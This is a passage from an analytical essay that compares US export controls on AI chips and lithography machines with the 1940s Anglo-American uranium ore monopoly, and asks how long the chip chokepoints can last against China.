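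The know-how is less certain to stay where it is. People take it with them when they change jobs, as former ASML employees did when they joined the Chinese EUV project.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in a few places, while people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely. On this view, AI should be harder to control than nuclear weapons.

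That is convincing for software, but not for ore or machines. Uranium turned out to be in many more places than Groves thought, and copying a description of a mirror is much easier than making the mirror. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites a similar finding from research on nuclear weapons, that knowing how to design a weapon often wasn't enough to build one.

China can also avoid EUV machines, as SMIC does when it makes 7 nm chips on DUV machines. Using DUV is a bit like using poor ore, because both let a country do without the best input by doing more work. But once refined, uranium from the poorest Central Asian ore was as good as uranium from the Congo, while chips made with DUV cost China more and are still worse than chips made with EUV.

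### A fixed requirement and a growing one

A first plutonium bomb takes a fixed quantity of uranium, but a country that wants to keep up in AI needs more chips every year. In an example with invented numbers, a country starts with none of some input and gets 20 units a year. In one case it needs 80 units in total. In the other it needs 80 units in the first year, and the amount it needs doubles every year after that.

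| End of year | Units collected | Fixed requirement | Growing requirement | Shortfall against the growing requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 120 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 320 | 260 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 640 | 560 |

The same supply gives the country enough after four years if the requirement is fixed, but leaves it further behind every year if the requirement grows. Doubling is a cautious assumption, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

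The example is unfair to China in one way, because Chinese supply is growing too. Under Epoch AI's forecasts, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would rise from 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 1% in 2028, while the gap widened from about 23 million H100-equivalents to about 99 million. At these growth rates, Huawei would catch up around 2042, but I wouldn't put much weight on that date because neither company is likely to sustain such growth for 16 years.

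Whether China's chip requirement grows depends on what it wants the chips for. It has to keep up with American purchases if it wants to match the United States, but it may need only a fixed number of chips to run a particular military system. Lind and Mastanduno warn in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that a country can be dangerous without catching up. Soviet technology trailed that of the United States from the 1970s onwards, but the Soviet Union remained a serious military threat.

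Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even one old, simple nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. So no single event, like the Soviet test of August 1949, will show that the chip controls have failed. A partial shortage of chips also does some damage, which was hardly true of uranium once the Soviet Union had enough to fill its reactors.

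Leading chips also keep improving. Uranium metal was the same in 1949 as in 1944, but TSMC has gone from 7 nm to 2 nm since 2018. A Chinese company that copies a machine from 2015 will still be more than a decade behind. This advantage lasts only as long as the leading companies keep improving their products, and they may slow down. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calculated in 2024 that, on the trends of the time, training one leading model would cost about 2.2% of American GDP in 2032, similar to the annual cost of the Apollo programme. If American companies decided that the next step was not worth the money, the technology China is trying to match would stop improving.

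### Doing more with fewer chips

Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power required. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to compete with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $5 million to $6 million, although critics noted that this figure excluded research and staff costs.

DeepSeek had trained on H800s, whose connections Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the October 2022 rules. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 policy brief, describes how DeepSeek got around the slow connections. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to manage the traffic between chips and keep the other units supplied with data.

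Sanctions do, to some extent, push Chinese engineers to find clever ways of doing more with less, a possibility the investor Nat Friedman has raised. But ICLE points out that this takes time the engineers could have spent on other work. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and money never had been.

Efficient methods also help whoever has more chips. Suppose one country has 1,000 units of computing power and another has 100, and a new method doubles what each unit can do. They now have the equivalent of 2,000 and 200. The second country can now reach capabilities that used to require up to 200 units, but it still has a tenth of the first country's computing power. Better algorithms therefore make it much harder to keep a particular capability from China, but they do less to close its gap with the leader unless the Chinese company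 keeps its method secret.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* similarly predicts that capabilities only a few rich developers have at first will spread slowly to those with less computing power. Controls may therefore affect when others get these capabilities more than whether they do.

### Chips wear out

Sengier's ore would have been just as useful after ten years in its drums as after two. Chips fail, and newer ones make them less competitive while they still work. If a country gets the same number each year and every chip lasts equally long, its stock eventually stops growing:

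largest stock = yearly supply × working life

Because chips age, controls that only slow a country's supply can keep it from ever having enough. A country that gets 20 units of chips a year, each lasting five years, will never have more than 100 at once. If it needs 120, it will never reach that number, though 20 units of uranium a year would add up to 120 in six years.

The result depends on how long the chips last. If the country kept them running for eight years, its ceiling would rise to 160 units and the country would have its 120 units after six years, as with uranium. Experts disagree about how long real chips stay useful, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

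Lithography machines last longer than chips as long as ASML keeps servicing them, which the governments concerned have not fully stopped.

Sellers could also design chips that can be disabled after sale, which was impossible with uranium ore. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews their authorisation, or that shut down if someone moves them to a forbidden country. The paper acknowledges that such features would not be perfectly secure. A government with good engineers would try hard to remove them, and they would give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

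### Present suppliers and future ones

Groves's 97% of uranium output and ASML's 100% of EUV machines are both weak measures of control because they cover only the producers of a particular year, and the danger comes from producers that haven't started yet. Horowitz and Kahn therefore call the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States temporary.

They don't say how temporary the chokepoints are. Uranium production in Saxony began about four months after Groves wrote his letter, while Chinese EUV chips are forecast to be years or decades away.

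These forecasts could be wrong in the way American estimates of Soviet uranium were, because they leave out any projects outsiders haven't heard of. But Chinese companies may also exaggerate their progress.

Export controls may themselves bring new producers into the market. ICLE quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks that refusing to sell China advanced chips plants "the seeds for competition" in industries that America dominates. The rapid growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2022 fits his argument, although they have made the least progress in lithography, where the expertise is hardest to acquire.

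The controls have also held Chinese companies back. ICLE cites Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS, who says they limited SMIC to tens of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month when it had planned for hundreds of thousands. China wanted its own lithography industry long before 2019. I think the controls mainly gave that industry customers, because Chinese factories had preferred ASML's machines while they could buy them.

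Thompson would sell China finished chips and tighten the controls on the machines that make them. This would take away some of Huawei's customers while protecting the narrower chokepoint. The H200 licences were a step in that direction, but Beijing then kept most of the chips out of the country. The United States cannot remove the incentive to build substitutes if the Chinese government wants them anyway.

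How long the controls need to last depends on how soon AI has a large effect. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks the restrictions will help China win in the long run unless that happens soon. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and supports the controls, suggested that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed 2030 or a little later. If these estimates are roughly right, a chokepoint that holds until the mid-2030s would cover the years that matter most. But if the important advances come in the 2040s, China may already be making its own EUV machines.

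### A stronger rival and sellers who lose money

The Soviet Union built a bomb even though its industry had almost no capacity to make pure calcium. China is the world's largest manufacturer and learns much better from imported technology than the Soviet Union did. For example, Lind and Mastanduno describe British exporters of chemical equipment whose Soviet customers would not accept the instruction "open valve A", so the exporters had to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise.

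This is probably the best reason to expect the chip controls to fail sooner than a comparison of ore and machines would suggest. But China's task is also harder than Stalin's. He could make up for weak industry by sending more people to dig, while China is attempting something that even strong industries have struggled to do.

The sellers' incentives have changed too. The Trust kept ore from the Soviet Union by buying it, so Union Minière was paid for every tonne, whereas ASML gets nothing for a machine it isn't allowed to sell. China accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2023, according to ICLE, and for about 16% in the first half of 2026.

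SemiAnalysis found that other customers made up for lost Chinese sales within a few quarters, and that the first two years of controls were among the best ever for American toolmakers. But those years coincided with a boom in AI chips. In a slump, when factories elsewhere stopped ordering, the Dutch or Japanese government would find it much harder to tell its companies to refuse Chinese orders.

The legal authority for chip controls is secure enough. The American export control law of 2018 has no expiry date, whereas Belgium gave Britain and the United States first refusal on Congolese ore for only ten years. The allies' cooperation is less secure. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls work only if allies bind themselves to a common system, because buyers can exploit gaps between separate national rules. It recommends combining limits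 on computing power with checks on who uses AI models and who rents chips through the cloud, since evading all of these at once is harder than evading one.

The 1940s offer no guide to Chinese retaliation because, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, the Soviet Union and the United States began the Cold War with hardly any trade to cut off. China could stop foreign car factories by withholding magnets, and in 2025 it used this leverage to get an American rule suspended.

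### Will chip controls outlast China's mineral controls?

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that chip chokepoints will last longer than the ore monopoly did. He asks which side's leverage would have lasted longer if both had pushed their controls to the limit, and compares the two in five ways.

He thinks mineral controls do most of their damage at the start, because they raise prices and high prices pay for new mines and refineries. After China's dispute with Japan in 2010, when by some estimates rare-earth prices rose tenfold, Japan found other suppliers. Chip controls, by contrast, keep Chinese companies from catching up the way they did in telecommunications and electric cars, by working with foreign companies and learning from them.

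He points out that Western firms developed the main methods of refining rare earths decades ago and could use them again to replace Chinese supplies. Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's stock to use in the meantime. China has no similar replacement for the best processors. He estimates that smuggled chips provide only 6% to 10% of China's AI computing capacity.

He compares the precision of the two countries' export controls by whom they hurt. A Chinese ban on rare-earth exports can also hurt Chinese magnet makers, because traders hoard and drive up prices inside China. American rules can block chips above a certain performance and allow weaker ones through, which keeps Chinese developers using American hardware and software.

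He uses "feedback" to mean what happens each time a country uses its leverage. Chinese restrictions push other governments to fund new mines. American chip companies sell worldwide, including weaker chips to China, and spend the revenue on developing better chips. Finally, he thinks the United States can sustain its controls because it has deep capital markets, whereas Chinese refining is becoming more expensive, partly because of pollution.

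Camba's argument about replaceability is strong, at least for EUV machines. Refining rare earths is dirty and unprofitable, but people outside China know how to do it. Camba acknowledges that heavy rare earths such as dysprosium will take longer to replace.

The rest of his argument is less convincing. China used its rare-earth leverage in 2010 and still dominated refining and magnet production 15 years later, which fits poorly with his description of that leverage as a "single-use weapon". China is also protecting its know-how, not just its ore. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in December 2023 China banned exports of the machinery for making rare-earth magnets, much as the United States and its allies restrict chipmaking tools.

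He also applies his point about adaptation mainly to one side. If a mineral ban creates a market for Australian refineries, a chip ban creates one for Chinese toolmakers. The Carnegie Endowment expects China's mineral leverage to weaken as other countries find new suppliers, but it also thinks Beijing is stalling until it can make advanced chips at home.

Camba's argument about feedback depends on China buying American chips, which strict controls would prevent. The licensed sales were too small to matter much to Nvidia. Camba also expected that a lack of good substitutes would limit Beijing's ability to block H200 imports, but Beijing kept most of the chips out anyway.

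Chip sales also do not necessarily make a country dependent in the way American officials hope. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen models, which overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular open-source models. Many of Qwen's users are Western companies that run it on American chips.

Camba considers how he might be wrong. In what he calls a "reversal shock", the allies quarrel or enforce the controls badly, and China recovers some ground. He expects any such gains to be temporary. I doubt this, because a lithography machine that China buys during a lapse can keep making chips for many years after the controls return.

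Even if chip controls last longer, China's mineral controls work faster. Car factories ran short of magnets within weeks, while the lack of an EUV machine takes years to affect how many chips a country can make. A government facing an immediate shortage may trade away a control whose benefits are a decade off, so China could use its minerals to get Washington to loosen the chip controls before its own leverage runs out.

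### Chips as fissile material

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb. Chips, like enriched uranium, are made through a difficult industrial process. The amount of computing power also largely determines what an AI model can do, just as the amount of fissile material influences the size of an explosion. The paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard tests.

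That correlation covers models whose training differed enormously in scale. It is good evidence that a group with a thousandth of the computing power will be far behind, but weaker evidence about a rival with a fifth or a tenth. The proposal's chip controls are also aimed chiefly at terrorists and other "rogue actors". To restrain rival states, it relies mainly on the threat that they could sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. A terrorist group will never build a lithography industry, so chip controls could work against such groups much as controls on fissile material do, even if China eventually makes its own chips.

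*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and his colleagues, extends the centrifuge comparison by likening a data centre to an enrichment plant. A country's enrichment capacity determines its "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could make enough uranium for one weapon. Computing power similarly limits how quickly a country can train an AI model. If a leading developer can train a model in three months, a country with a tenth of the computing power would need about 30 months, assuming equally good software. By then the leader would probably have moved on to better models.

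They also see limits to the comparison. Border guards can detect radiation from uranium but not from a chip, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes. A more serious problem is that someone who steals a trained model's weights can skip the training. A thief who steals plutonium can skip the reactor too, but the amount stolen limits the number of bombs, whereas stolen weights can run on as many machines as the thief has. Those machines still need chips, so controls would still limit how widely a country could use a stolen model.

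Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear analogy itself. They say that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, an input that a few countries can withhold from everyone else. They cite the smuggling of Nvidia's chips and the likelihood that Chinese companies will learn to make their own. They think export controls can delay the technology's spread, and that governments should decide how to use that time instead of expecting to prevent the spread altogether.

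The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that bombs and AI models both need scarce physical inputs, but argues that the important similarities end there, because AI has no clear line between civil and military programmes. Jensen Huang also rejects the comparison with atomic bombs, calling it stupid, though his company, Nvidia, would make more money if governments agreed with him (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*).

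I think Horowitz and Kahn are right that the controls buy time, but they draw too sharp a contrast with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear equipment also only delayed Pakistan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

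One lesson in Hatz's review is that international control needs the consent of rival powers. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy to the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. They point out that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers felt vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

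*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar treaty for chips, under which countries could buy large numbers of the best ones if they accepted rules on safe and secure use and let others verify their compliance. China would have less reason to evade such a treaty than an embargo, but it would have to believe that the rules were not designed to keep it behind.

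### Ore or enrichment plants?

A lithography machine may be better compared with a reactor or an enrichment plant, which turns a raw material into something valuable, than with uranium ore. Silicon, the raw material of chips, is so common that nobody has tried to corner it, but the equipment that turns it into chips is scarce.

*Bring ban faster SIMD semiconductors into the Overton window*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the Manhattan Project to argue for regulating AI chips. It says that research took less than 10% of the project's budget, and that the difficult and expensive part was making the uranium-235 and plutonium. By 1945, the plants that made them were about as large as the car industry.

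Controls on enrichment equipment worked better than controls on ore, but they were far from permanent. Despite its modest industry, Pakistan began enriching uranium well under ten years after Khan brought his centrifuge designs home.

EUV machines should be harder for China to copy than Urenco's centrifuges were for Pakistan. Pakistan could buy many centrifuge parts from ordinary industrial firms, while so few firms make EUV mirrors and lasers that governments can watch each of them. Pakistan also needed only enough enriched uranium for a few bombs, and its centrifuges did not have to be as good as Urenco's. Chinese EUV machines will have to expose wafers quickly and reliably for years, or the chips will cost too much to make in large numbers.

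On the other hand, China has far more money and engineers than Pakistan had. The prototype in Shenzhen, with its second-hand parts and former ASML staff, looks much like an early stage of what Khan did. Enrichment is the better comparison for the machines, and it suggests that a chokepoint in equipment can hold for years or even decades, but that a large country willing to pay will eventually overcome it. For the chips themselves, the closest precedent is probably the Soviet computer industry, which also needed large numbers of products that kept improving.

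### The properties compared

In the table, "established" means the evidence is strong and few people contest it. The last column also shows whether each property suggests that chip chokepoints will last longer than the ore monopoly or not as long.

| Property | Uranium ore in the 1940s | Chips and lithography machines | Status and effect on how long chip controls last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present suppliers | Trust group had 97% of output | ASML makes every commercial EUV machine | Established, but says little about duration |
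| Time for a rival to start producing | Saxony began within a year of the war's end | Estimates for Chinese EUV run from 2028 to 2044 | Disputed; probably longer |
| Quality of the substitute | Poor ore gives the same metal | DUV gives weaker chips at higher cost | Established; longer |
| Quantity needed | Fixed for a first bomb | Grows for a country trying to match the leader | Disputed, because China may not need to match it; longer if it does |
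| Ageing | Ore keeps | Chips wear out and fall behind | Established that they age, disputed how fast; longer |
| Improvement of the leading product | None | New chips roughly every year | Established so far, disputed whether it will continue; longer |
| Better methods | Plants learned to recover more uranium from poor ore | Algorithms get more from each chip | Established; shorter for a fixed capability, disputed for the gap with the leader |
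| The rival's industry | Weak and damaged by war | Large, and good at learning from imports | Established; shorter |
| Reward for building substitutes | High, because the bomb was urgent | High, and rising as controls tighten | Established that it exists, disputed how much it speeds China up; shorter |
| Sellers' interests | The Trust paid them for the ore | They lose sales to China | Established, though other customers have made up for it so far; shorter |
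| Retaliation | Almost none possible | Rare earths and other minerals | Established that it has won concessions, disputed how long it will work; shorter |
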